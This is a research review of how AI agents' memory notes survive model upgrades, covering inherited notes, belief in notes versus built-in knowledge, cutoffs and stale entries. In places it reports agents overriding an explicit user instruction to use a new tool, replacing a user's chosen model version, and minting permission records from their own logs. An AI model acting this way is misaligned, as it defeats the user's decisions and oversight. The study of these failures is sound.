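Without the raw history, Qwen couldn't restore what Llama had left out. *MIGRO* (2026), a paper on a memory system meant to outlast its model, states this limit formally. The memory is written before anyone knows the later questions. If two histories produce the same memory but a question has different answers in each, no reader can be certain of answering correctly from the memory alone. The office agent's billing note, for example, could have come from a January message that mentioned the bank's approval or from one that didn't.

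With the raw history, Qwen succeeded in 34 cases at the 90% target, 28 at 95% and 22 at 99%. It still failed in 14 cases at 90%, so access to the record doesn't guarantee a good repair, even for a model that had made better notes from the same material. Llama failed every time because it reached its output limit before it finished, and a higher limit might have changed this result. Goyal and Ray also changed the repairing model and the direction together, so the comparison doesn't show how well Llama would have repaired its own notes.

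Llama probably failed without the raw history because it damaged good notes when it rewrote them, as it did in the restyling test when it dropped exact codes. In the earlier test, Llama scored about 126% of its own-store score using Qwen's unedited notes. Those notes therefore contained more than enough information to meet the 90% target, but Llama's rewritten versions never met it. An operator in this case should have kept the inherited store unchanged.

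A new model should replace its predecessor's notes only if it takes better ones. Llama scored 47.5% with the notes it inherited and 37.6% with those it wrote from the full history. Rewriting the notes is more promising when the new model is the more capable one. The study strongly supports keeping the original record, since no repair of notes worked without it.

### Do larger models lose as much?

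The study covers only one pair of small models, and neither is a later version of the other, so it doesn't reproduce an ordinary upgrade. Each history also fit into both models' context windows, which years of an agent's records would not. All the questions concerned facts, so they didn't test whether the new model would keep an old promise or apply a preference as its predecessor had.

The closest test on larger models found almost no loss. Huang and colleagues had five models build memory stores from the long conversations in LoCoMo, and had each model answer 1,540 questions using each of the five stores. This is the same crossed design, with 25 combinations instead of four.

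| Reader | Correct with its own store | Range with the other models' stores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.3% | 85.6–86.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.8% | 86.4–87.4% |
| Sol 6.1 | 87.9% | 88.4–89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.9% | 88.2–90.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.0% | 93.3–93.6% |

The five readers averaged 89.0% with their own stores and 88.9% with inherited ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher with its own store than with any other, and Sol 6.1 scored slightly lower with its own than with any other. Changing the writer moved a reader's score by at most 1.9 points, while changing the reader moved the score on a given store by 6.8 to 8.1 points.

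The design of the store may explain this as much as the strength of the models. ContextFact, Huang and colleagues' memory system, writes one entry for each fact and includes the reasons, circumstances and outcome, even if they came up at different points in the conversation. Rules add calendar dates to phrases such as "last week" before the model writes anything. The system later checks its summaries of people, places and projects against the original conversation. A store built this way would be more likely to keep the bank's condition with the billing date, whichever model wrote the entries.

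A less careful system can leave a larger gap even with a current model. In Peng's test of Mem0, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 11 points when it used GPT-4o-mini's notes. Huang and colleagues' questions are about ordinary conversations, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Goyal and Ray's results on exact codes.

In a crossed test on the same conversations, Fu and colleagues also found little benefit from a model reading its own notes. They report, however, that the choice of reader affects which questions go wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash on questions that combine several facts, whichever model had built the store. Qwen 3.8 Flash did best on questions that require inferences from the conversation. An upgrade could therefore leave the overall score unchanged and still make the agent worse at one kind of question.

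*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) suggests that switching to a weaker reader lowers scores most when the store is good. A Gemini model and Qwen3-32B answered from the same stores, built by six memory systems. When Qwen3-32B replaced Gemini as the reader, the score fell from 88.4 to 72.8 with the best system, A-MEM, but stayed at 41.5 with the worst, Mem0. The ranking of the systems barely changed.

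A smaller crossed test by Yang, Yan and colleagues adds little. They used gpt-oss-120b and gemma-4-31B as both writers and readers and found no advantage for summaries written by the same model, ruling out effects larger than 3.8 points. But the summaries barely helped either reader, so there was little benefit to lose by changing the writer.

### Repairs by larger models

Tests with larger models also give a better idea of what a rebuild can achieve. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory of facts about a person, which a model had worked out from a year of simulated emails, messages, calendar entries and other records. After a change of model, the new model worked out the facts again from the same records. The paper tested a move from Qwen3.5-9B to the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the reverse move, and a switch to another model of the smaller size. In all three cases, at least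 97% of the answers that were correct before the switch stayed correct.

Of the 41 items that failed, 32 depended on the person's own definitions, although such items made up only 6 of the 48 in each store. "Important contacts", for example, might mean anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. To update the list, the model has to find every relevant meeting, apply the time limit and count correctly, because no single message contains the answer.

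Xu and colleagues tested how well models could give the correct values after some of the records had changed. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got only 7.1% of the changed values right even when it could see every relevant record, so it lacked the ability to use the evidence. The larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got 91.8% right with every record but 50.0% with a limited selection, which left out evidence it needed. These results fit Goyal and Ray's finding that raw history helps only if the repairing model can use it.

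The smaller model did much better when it wrote a short program to calculate the value and software ran it on the records. For changed definitions, its programs were right 69% of the time, compared with 7% when it worked out the answer itself. An operator could use this method for any stored value that follows from a clear rule, such as a list of overdue invoices. The method wouldn't help with the billing note, whose meaning depends on what somebody wrote.

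An operator may not need to rebuild anything if the store already holds the exact records. *MIGRO* keeps the text of each observation with its speaker, time and source, and uses approximate vectors only to find the text. A new model reads the inherited records and adds its own. This retained 99.9% of the quality the new model achieved by reprocessing the full history. The new model had no omissions to repair because no earlier model had decided what to leave out.

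### A short test before the switch

Goyal and Ray advise operators to test the new model on the old store, and they checked whether 20 questions could predict the results on the other 140. The predictions correlated fairly well with the full scores (0.86) but were off by about 10 points on average. On a memory format the test hadn't been calibrated for, the average error rose to 12 points, and the predictions were on average 3 points too high.

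Such a test could reveal that the new model can hardly use the old store, but it could easily miss a smaller loss, such as the 13 points Qwen lost with Llama's notes. To tell a bad store from a model that reads poorly, the operator would also need to ask some questions with the original evidence attached, which is possible only while that evidence still exists.

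## Whether the new model believes the note or its own knowledge

Goyal and Ray used random codes as answers, so neither of their models could answer correctly without reading the memory. Real notes are often about things a model has also learned in training. The office agent's note "Stable version of the library is 4.2" is about public software, and the successor may have learned a different version. It has to act on the note, act on its own knowledge, or look for more evidence.

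### Stubbornness and credulity

The note and the model's built-in knowledge can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Built-in knowledge is right | Built-in knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Note is right | No conflict | A model that ignores the note is stubborn |
| Note is wrong | A model that follows the note is credulous | The model needs a third source |

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a stubborn agent. Its memory contained an instruction to use gradio.Image(), a command from a Python library for building web interfaces, but the agent wrote the older form, gradio.inputs.Image(), with 95.5% confidence. A credulous agent would follow an outdated note even though it knew the newer command.

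### How much weight a note deserves

Let *r* be the probability that the note is right and *p* the probability that the model's own knowledge is right. If their errors are independent, the note alone is right with probability *r*(1 − *p*), and the model's knowledge alone with probability *p*(1 − *r*). When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the note is

*r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)]

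Suppose that 90% of the old notes about software versions are right and that the predecessor's own knowledge of versions is right 70% of the time. When the two conflict, the note is right with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If the successor's knowledge is right 95% of the time, that probability falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, so the successor should usually go with its own answer. A model should follow the note when the note is more likely to be right than the model's own knowledge.

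Private facts are different because more training on public text doesn't teach a model who signs off client emails at one company. If the successor's guess has a 1% chance of being right and the note disagrees with it, the note is right with a probability of 99.9%. A better-informed successor should therefore trust old notes less on public facts and just as much as before on private ones. The note about version 4.2 could be about either kind of fact, since it may record the latest release or the version the company has chosen.

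Two models from one developer probably learned from much of the same text, so it is doubtful that their errors are independent. If they share errors, they disagree less often, and the more reliable source is even more likely to be right when they do. In the second example, independence implies that both sources are right 85.5% of the time. If the true figure were 88%, the chance that the note is right in a disagreement would fall from 32% to 22%. The values of *r* and *p* also vary from fact to fact, and a successor can't estimate how reliable its predecessor's notes are unless somebody has checked a sample.

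### Early experiments

Early experiments seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two of them. In a 2021 study, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time when a document contradicted it. In a later study, they followed the document about 96% of the time. The 2021 study had swapped one name for another in an existing passage, which left clues that something was wrong. The later study used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

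Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, found that models adopted a document's false answer much more often than they rejected its correct one. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, first without a document and then with one in which they had sometimes changed the answer. When only the model's original answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time. When only the document was right, the six models kept their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time.

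The models followed a document less often when its claim was further from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their original answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, GPT-4o first answered 20 mg, though the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document that said 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when the document said 300 mg.

### Newer models and a false statement

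Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each model saw a sentence with a false answer in three situations: with only the question in the prompt, after the model had given its own answer in the conversation, and with an instruction to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The last test used 100 of the questions. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

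| Model | Statement alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Without the statement, the models answered 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the statement often replaced one wrong answer with another. But the models' original mistakes don't explain the high rates. In another version of the test, the prompt included the model's original answer, and GPT-5.5 adopted the false one about 98% of the time whether its original answer was right or wrong.

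The first column is the closest to how an agent reads its memory. Anthropic instructs Claude to view the memory directory before doing anything else, so Claude reads the note before giving its own answer. In that situation, how well the model knew the fact made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted false statements about 100% of the obscure subjects and 98.7% of the well-known ones, with subjects classed by how many people read their Wikipedia pages. When its own answer was already in the conversation, the figures were 95.3% and 71.7%. The second prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may account for part of the change.

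If memory notes have the same effect, a successor with better knowledge will follow old notes almost as readily as its predecessor did, even though it should override more of them under the probability rule. An operator could ask the new model for its answer before showing it the note, which adds a step.

The instruction to use its own knowledge had the largest effect, but it would be a bad general rule for an agent with memory, because the agent would also discard private facts. The instruction also gives less protection when the false text is longer and plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge alone. It got 89.2% right when the accompanying passage agreed with what it knew, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible false claim, and 33.7% when the passage made a plausible one. An outdated note is usually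 plausible because it was once true.

### Model size and the wording of the note

Larger models tend to rely more on what they learned in training, but size doesn't reliably predict what a particular model will do. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, false statements such as a wrong capital for a country. Model size correlated at 0.53 with the tendency to give the memorized answer. The later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, lowered that tendency by 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 in one version of Ministral-3. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the tendency by up to 95 points in Qwen3-14B.

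The wording of a false statement also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) expressed the same falsehoods in 19 ways and compared 16 models. "Remember that London is the capital of France" was among the more persuasive forms, as were appeals to an authority. Models were less likely to accept a claim that contained "might" or reported what somebody's brother believed. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models were harder to persuade than smaller ones, but the Qwen3 assistants showed no clear change with size. A reminder in a notes file may therefore persuade a model more than a hedged note would.

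A predecessor can also make its successor more likely to believe a note by leaving out a word such as "probably". Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, had agents decide whether to give people access to a system. A note falsely said that a user named Alice was an administrator. When the note stated this as a fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 81% of her requests, whether or not the note named a source. When the note said she was "probably" an administrator, Claude granted none of them and GPT-4o-mini granted 40%.

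Kwon also found that two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, turned a tentative remark into a confident fact in every test, while a store that kept each message word for word never did. A successor that reads consolidated notes may therefore be unable to tell which ones began as guesses.

None of these studies tests successive generations of one model line on the same questions, so they don't show whether replacing a model with its direct successor usually makes an agent more or less likely to believe a note that conflicts with its own knowledge.

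### Why a successor may take a note for its own conclusion

A model doesn't remember writing its own notes, so it can tell them from its predecessor's only by labels, wording or content. If the system prompt calls the store the agent's own memory and the notes say "I checked this", a successor could mistake an older model's guess for something it had worked out itself. Claude's false note about Mt. Moon shows that a model can also be wrong to trust its own conclusions.

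Believing that an answer is its own can make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice from a fictitious second model and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also less likely to change answers they could see.

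When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. This is the best evidence that naming the predecessor in a note could make a successor more willing to correct it.

However, a predecessor's note might not get this extra weight even without a label. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten frontier models often rated an action more favorably when the conversation implied that they had taken it themselves. The bias was strongest for actions the model really had just taken, and much weaker or absent for actions by another model or a human. Kumaran and colleagues found something similar when they asked a model the very easy question of which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with a wrong one. The model corrected the answer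 74.5% of the time. These results suggest that the bias is largest when the text both appears to be the model's own and really is. A successor from the same family may write so much like its predecessor that it matters less which of them wrote the note, but neither study tested this.

### A direct comparison with the probability rule

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment also shows how far a model departs from the rule, because they calculate the ideal answer the same way. The other model's stated accuracy replaces *r* and Gemma's confidence in its first answer replaces *p*, so Gemma should switch only when the stated accuracy is higher than its confidence.

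When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched far too readily. Advice from a model with 50% accuracy is worthless on a question with two options, yet Gemma followed it more than half the time unless its confidence in its own answer was above 0.77. For advice from a model with 70% accuracy, the threshold was 0.96 when it should have been 0.70. Advice that disagreed with Gemma's answer lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under the rule, while advice that agreed had close to the correct effect.

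Gemma was less credulous when it could see its first answer. When the advice contradicted that answer, Gemma switched 39% of the time if the answer was shown and 85% of the time if it was hidden. A model can therefore be both too attached to its own answers and too easily moved by contradiction, and which error dominates depends on whether it can see its first answer.

### Memory, documents and earlier messages

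The available experiments do not show that models generally trust text more because it comes from memory. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) put the same false item in the prompt as a memory, a document or an earlier message, next to a current entry with the correct value. The table shows how often four Qwen3 models acted on the false item.

| Model | Memory | Document | Earlier message |
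|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.7% | 61.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The three smaller models relied on the document more than the memory, while the largest showed no significant difference. All four relied on the memory somewhat more than the earlier message. In a related test, the models followed the false item more often, by 23 to 39 percentage points on average, when a label marking it as notes was removed. But the models were small, and the note conflicted with other text in the prompt rather than with anything the model had learned in training.

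A larger model was more likely to use a false claim when a tool call returned it than when it appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code of an invented item and let it abstain. Claude used a false code in 0 of 22 valid trials when the code was in one of its earlier messages, and in 14 of 24 when it came from a tool call, as Claude's memory does. When the test was repeated, the counts were 0 of 24 for earlier messages and 7 of 24 for tool calls.

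Claude seems to rely on a record because the task directs it to consult that record, and probably not because the record is in a tool result. In a third test, Bronder told Claude in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text. Claude used the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the code was in the tool result, and in all 60 when it was in the text. An agent's memory instructions also direct it to consult saved records, so a claim with no influence as a passing remark might gain influence once the agent has saved it and read it back.

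The same thing can happen when a model writes the memory. In a test from *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), the model received a log of the agent's own actions and created 171 permission records that cited only that log, compared with 4 when the log contained neutral text.

### Labels, warnings and second sources

If a successor can mistake an old note for its own, the obvious remedy is to label each note with its writer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing the writer, the time, the supporting evidence and the confidence with each note. How much the label helps depends on the model that reads it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages, then told them that some source had chosen a wrong option. The table shows how often a model that had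 first answered correctly switched to that option.

| Model | "Another AI assistant" | "A subject expert" | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 37.0% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 17.0% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.1% | 66.0% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma took the stated reliability into account, as the probability rule requires. GPT-5.4 mostly kept its answer whatever the prompt said about the source, and Qwen3-32B switched about as often for a bad source as for a good one. An operator who had measured the accuracy of the old notes could usefully include it in the prompt for Claude or Gemma, but Qwen3-32B would probably ignore it. The models answered without reasoning first. Ravikiran and Vohra also didn't measure how often the models switched to the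 same option by chance, so the smallest rates may mean little.

Model size probably matters too. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) found that commercially hosted models respected visible labels showing where a memory came from, and it cites earlier work in which several small open models did not.

General warnings about memory work less well:

- A label that said "unverified" reduced wrong decisions in Kwon's tests, but by very different amounts from model to model. An instruction not to trust the memory made every model refer every case to a human, even when the memory was correct.
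- Bronder added details to the tool result that marked the record as unchecked. Claude Opus 5 used the false code about as often as before, in 15 of 24 trials, and gave the right code in 3 of 12 trials instead of 11.
- Asking "Are you sure?" made agents less accurate in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), by an average of 10% to 28% depending on the memory system, because they tended to repeat answers that the memory had shaped.

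Giving the models a second source worked much better. When Kwon gave three models a reliable staff directory as well as the false note, they made no wrong decisions and referred nothing to a human. In one version of Bronder's experiment, Claude Opus 5 could check the code with a reliable tool. It used the tool in all 144 trials and answered every one correctly. A second source that is out of date would give less protection.

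When an agent can't settle a conflict, it also needs to tell someone. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent programs on tasks in which the evidence contradicted either the model's knowledge or other evidence. The agents mentioned the competing answers most often in the first tenth of their work, but several then gave a wrong final answer without mentioning any remaining doubt. Telling the agents to report uncertainty often made them do so more, but it also tended to make their answers less accurate.

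### An experiment on inherited notes

Much of this evidence comes from tests in which a document or a sentence in the prompt contradicted the model. That applies to *ClashEval*, *Task Matters*, Jeripity Venkata's tests and the comparisons of model size and wording. The studies that did imitate a memory store used researchers' own false notes, mostly about invented people, rooms or codes. None of them gave a successor real notes from its predecessor about facts that the successor also knew from training. An experiment could do this in five steps:

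1. An older model writes notes on several hundred public facts and as many private ones. The researchers check every note, which gives them *r*.
2. The newer model answers the same questions several times without the notes. Its answers give an estimate of *p* for each fact and sort the facts into the four cases.
3. The newer model answers again with each note, which the researchers present as its own earlier note, a note by the named older model, an unlabeled memory, a document or a user's message.
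4. The newer model also writes notes of its own, and the researchers present these in the same five ways. This separates the effect of who wrote a note from the effect of who the model thinks wrote it.
5. The researchers count how often the newer model is stubborn or credulous, and compare its choices with the probability rule.

The researchers would have to compare the model's answers with and without the note, because asking it what influenced them is unreliable. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer.

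Tests of an agent that takes many steps should also look beyond its first answer. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) proposes recording whether a misleading memory changes the agent's action, whether the change lasts, and whether the agent later recovers. Some runs should also let the agent look facts up, since an agent that checks a doubtful note may do no harm even if it would otherwise have believed it.

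The design needs to include private facts because naming the older model might help the successor reject wrong notes about software versions but also lead it to ignore instructions such as "No client emails without sign-off". If it did both, the operator would be better off without the label.

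## What happens when notes and models have different knowledge cutoffs

A successor choosing between its own knowledge and the note "Stable version of the library is 4.2" has to determine which is more recent. That depends on when the predecessor wrote the note, when the information in it was current, and the successor's knowledge cutoff.

Suppose the predecessor had a cutoff of January 2025 and wrote the note in March 2026. If it looked up the version on the library's website that day, the information is from March 2026, but if it relied on its built-in knowledge, the information is from January 2025 at the latest. A successor with a cutoff of January 2026 should usually trust the note in the first case and its own knowledge in the second, but the note's wording and timestamp could be the same in both.

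Notes drawn from a predecessor's built-in knowledge are rarely of much use to a successor with a later cutoff, but notes from observation can tell it things it doesn't know. Developers need time to train and test a model after its data ends, so every model enters service some months out of date. If the successor's training data ends in January 2026 and the company switches to it in June, everything the agent observed in between is newer than anything the successor learned in training.

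A stated cutoff is only an approximate guide to what a model knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and that some developers publish no cutoff at all. A model may also have read thousands of pages about a library's older versions and only a few about its newest one, so it may not recall the newest version even if that version came out before the cutoff.

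### The library note in three cases

Suppose first that the successor knows of version 5.0. The company may still be using 4.2. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes an agent working on a project that depended on an old version of the web framework Django. The agent assumed that a setting from a newer version applied and searched for evidence about it without first checking which version the project used. Knowing that 5.0 exists gives the successor a reason to check the company's files, but not to rewrite the note.

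Suppose a note mentions version 4.2, which came out after the successor's cutoff, and the latest version in the successor's training data is 4.0. The successor might conclude that 4.2 doesn't exist and wrongly "correct" the note. But its training data wouldn't include a release after its cutoff even if the release was real, so the absence of 4.2 isn't evidence against the note.

If the note has no date, the successor can't tell which situation it is in. The memory store may record when the predecessor saved the note, as Managed Agents does, but not how old the information was. Consolidation can also hide the information's age, because a rewritten note gets a new timestamp even if nobody checked the fact again. Keeping the original transcript also helps here, because it shows whether the predecessor looked up the version or stated it without checking.

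### True events that a model takes for fiction

When AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025, the model denied that it was 2025 (Storyboard18, *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, 2025). Its training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access at first. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused Karpathy of trickery until it could look up live information.

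Web search didn't entirely solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning from February 2026. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model suspected that news stories from 2026 were satire or came from an alternate reality. It described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, though both were real models. When the prompt gave the current date, it treated this as further evidence that somebody was testing it. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a user who saw only those would not have noticed the confusion.

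This habit could do more damage when a successor rewrites old notes. While editing a newsletter about recent events in AI, Gemini 3 decided to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario", according to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. A model that consolidated an agent's memory on that assumption might mark real events as hypothetical or leave them out. These anecdotes about one model don't show how common the habit is.

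A Stanford experiment suggests why stating the date may not be enough. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year models treat as the present, both by asking for the current year and by having them continue sentences that began "In [year] there". A model's implied present was the earliest year for which it was more likely to continue with "is" or "will" than with "was". Across 13 models without assistant training, the implied present was on average about 10 months from the training cutoff.

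When the prompt stated a different year, the models gave that year 94.6% of the time when asked directly, but the present implied by their choice of verbs changed only 1.7% of the time. A model can report the right date and still choose its verbs as if its cutoff were today. The test used short sentences and open models, so it doesn't show that a model will misread a dated note.

### Old versions in new code

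Software provides more systematic evidence, because public registries list every release. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two coding agents on 60 tasks that called for software packages but didn't name any. Claude Opus 5.5 specified an outdated version in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

The results depended heavily on whether the agent looked up the version. GitHub Actions, a service that automates tasks for software projects, has no standard command for adding the latest release of a package. Both models wrote an outdated version from memory in all 30 runs, such as version 4 of a package that had reached 7.0.1. For Python packages, the agents mostly used a command that finds the latest release, and neither had any outdated results. For Java packages, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and had 6 outdated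 results, while DeepSeek checked it in 14 and had 19.

Not all of these choices were mistakes, because the study counts any version but the latest as outdated. For example, both agents chose old releases of the programming language Kotlin for a project that had to run on Java 7.

A successor with the same habit could replace a correct version in a note with an older one. Two reports describe AI tools overriding instructions or existing code in a similar way. Microsoft (2026) gave an agent a task for which it had released a new command-line tool. The agent used the older tool, which far more tutorials describe. When Microsoft explicitly told it to use the new one, it decided that the request was imprecise and used the old one anyway. In a Google forum post, *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant*, Luiz_Gabriel_dos_San complains that Google's coding assistant kept replacing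 the model Gemini Flash Lite in a project with an April 2025 version of Gemini Flash.

In a later post, Microsoft (2026) says such failures happen because the agent makes a plan from its training before it reads any documentation. Claude's memory instructions might reduce this problem, since they tell it to read its notes first.

### When a model doubts a correct update

Sharma and colleagues also tested YUL, a program that checks each version against the registry. If the version is outdated, YUL blocks the change and gives the agent the latest version. With YUL running, Claude Opus 5.5 ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs in which it had first written an outdated version, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54.

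DeepSeek often doubted the corrections before accepting them. In 9 of its 30 GitHub Actions runs and 2 of its Java runs, it suspected a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate a model. In one run it wrote that a real version number "doesn't sound real", and in another it insisted that version 7 of a package didn't exist.

Claude Opus 5.5 didn't express this suspicion. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the program it ran in, Claude Code, identifies where the correction comes from and tells the model to treat it as coming from the user. DeepSeek ran in OpenCode, which returned the same text as an error message with no source. The explanation is plausible, but each model ran in a different program, so the study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the program. An unsourced note about an unfamiliar version would look much like the message DeepSeek distrusted. Adding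 "from the package registry, October 2" might make a successor more likely to accept it.

DeepSeek's doubts are compatible with the experiments in which models accepted nearly every false statement about a film director. ClashEval found that models resist a claim more when it is further from what they expect. The false statements were plausible, while a version number three major releases ahead is surprising even though it is true. The doubts also rarely determined the outcome.

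A model can accept an update and still be unable to use it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries, made after most of the models' cutoffs. Given a short description of the change, the models at least partly adopted it in 74.6% of their programs, but only 42.6% of those programs ran. When the models also had the full documentation, 66.4% ran. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own code raised the share that ran by about 11 percentage points. The models were older and mostly small, so current ones would probably do better. Still, a predecessor that records a new command should include an example of its use, since its successor may never have seen one.

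### Notes about the predecessor itself

A note can become false when the model changes, even if nothing else does. Suppose the office agent's store contains these lines:

- "I am Claude Opus 4.7."
- "My knowledge ends in January 2025."
- "I cannot browse the web."

Each line could have been true of the predecessor but false of the successor, because "I" now refers to a different model. A successor that believed the second line might distrust its own correct knowledge of later events. The third line may never have described the model. Perhaps the operator hadn't given the agent a browser that day.

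There seems to be no published case of a successor adopting such a note, and no experiment designed to look for one. The nearest evidence is that models have little reliable information about themselves with which to reject it. In *Cursor AI not providing model I chose*, a thread on a coding program's forum, users explain that models often misreport their own version and training date. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, from the same forum, reports that users saw the same errors when they connected to Anthropic's models directly. The operator can prevent most of the problem by stating the model's name and cutoff in the system prompt and deleting such lines from memory.

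Outdated notes about what the agent can't do are the most likely to go uncorrected. If a successor reads "I cannot browse the web" and never tries, it gets no evidence that the note is wrong. An agent can check its list of tools, but it has to think to do so.

An experiment on another kind of limit suggests that a new model often won't check whether a limit in its notes still applies. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six short notes about a business and let them check the sources of two before making a decision. One note prohibited a certain discount because of past losses, but a later record had withdrawn the prohibition. The models checked that note's source about 20% of the time when it contained the prohibition and 67% of the time when neutral text replaced it.

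In the main test, the models followed the outdated prohibition in 116 of 150 cases. When Nakayashiki made sure that they saw the updated record, they followed it in 145 of 150. These were recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They could use the correction once they had it, but they didn't look for it. Nakayashiki wrote the notes, so the study doesn't show whether models treat a real predecessor's notes the same way.

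### When the facts change

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent did worse with a memory it only added to than with no memory. In each of 50 runs, the agent faced 160 tasks in four phases of 40. It had to choose the tool that the simulation accepted for each type of task, without being told which one that was. After every choice, it learned whether the tool had worked and could update its memory. In the third phase, the accepted tools changed completely, and an agent that kept all its old records continued to choose tools that no longer worked.

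Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when outdated entries make memory worse than none:

*ξη* > *b*

Here *ξ* is the probability that the search returns an outdated entry, *η* is the probability that the agent follows it, and *b* is the benefit from entries that are still correct. If the search returns an outdated entry 80% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, the correct entries have to add at least 40 percentage points to make up for the errors.

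Their method, TEPA, retires entries that new evidence contradicts:

1. Each entry has a key, which identifies its subject, and a value. For the office agent, the key might be *library, version* and the value *4.2*.
2. When new evidence arrives under the same key, the software adds one to the entry's support count *s* if the value matches, or to its conflict count *f* if it doesn't.
3. It estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as *q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). It retires the entry if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the entry's recent success rate falls below 0.34 over at least three outcomes.
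4. A retired entry moves to an archive that ordinary searches skip. A new value can replace it after three supporting results.

The test of recent success is essential for well-established entries. An entry with 10 confirmations would need 25 contradictions before *q* fell below 0.3.

The next table shows the success rates after the change. The last column comes from a separate test in which DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions about facts that had changed.

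| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files and tools | Questions about changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 | |
| Keeps every entry | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.583 |
| Keeps only the latest value | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.890 |
| Retires contradicted entries (TEPA) | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.890 |

Keeping only the latest value failed with the tools because the agent saved only choices that had worked. The outdated choice stayed in memory until the agent happened to find the new one. When the store received the new facts directly, replacing the old value worked as well as TEPA.

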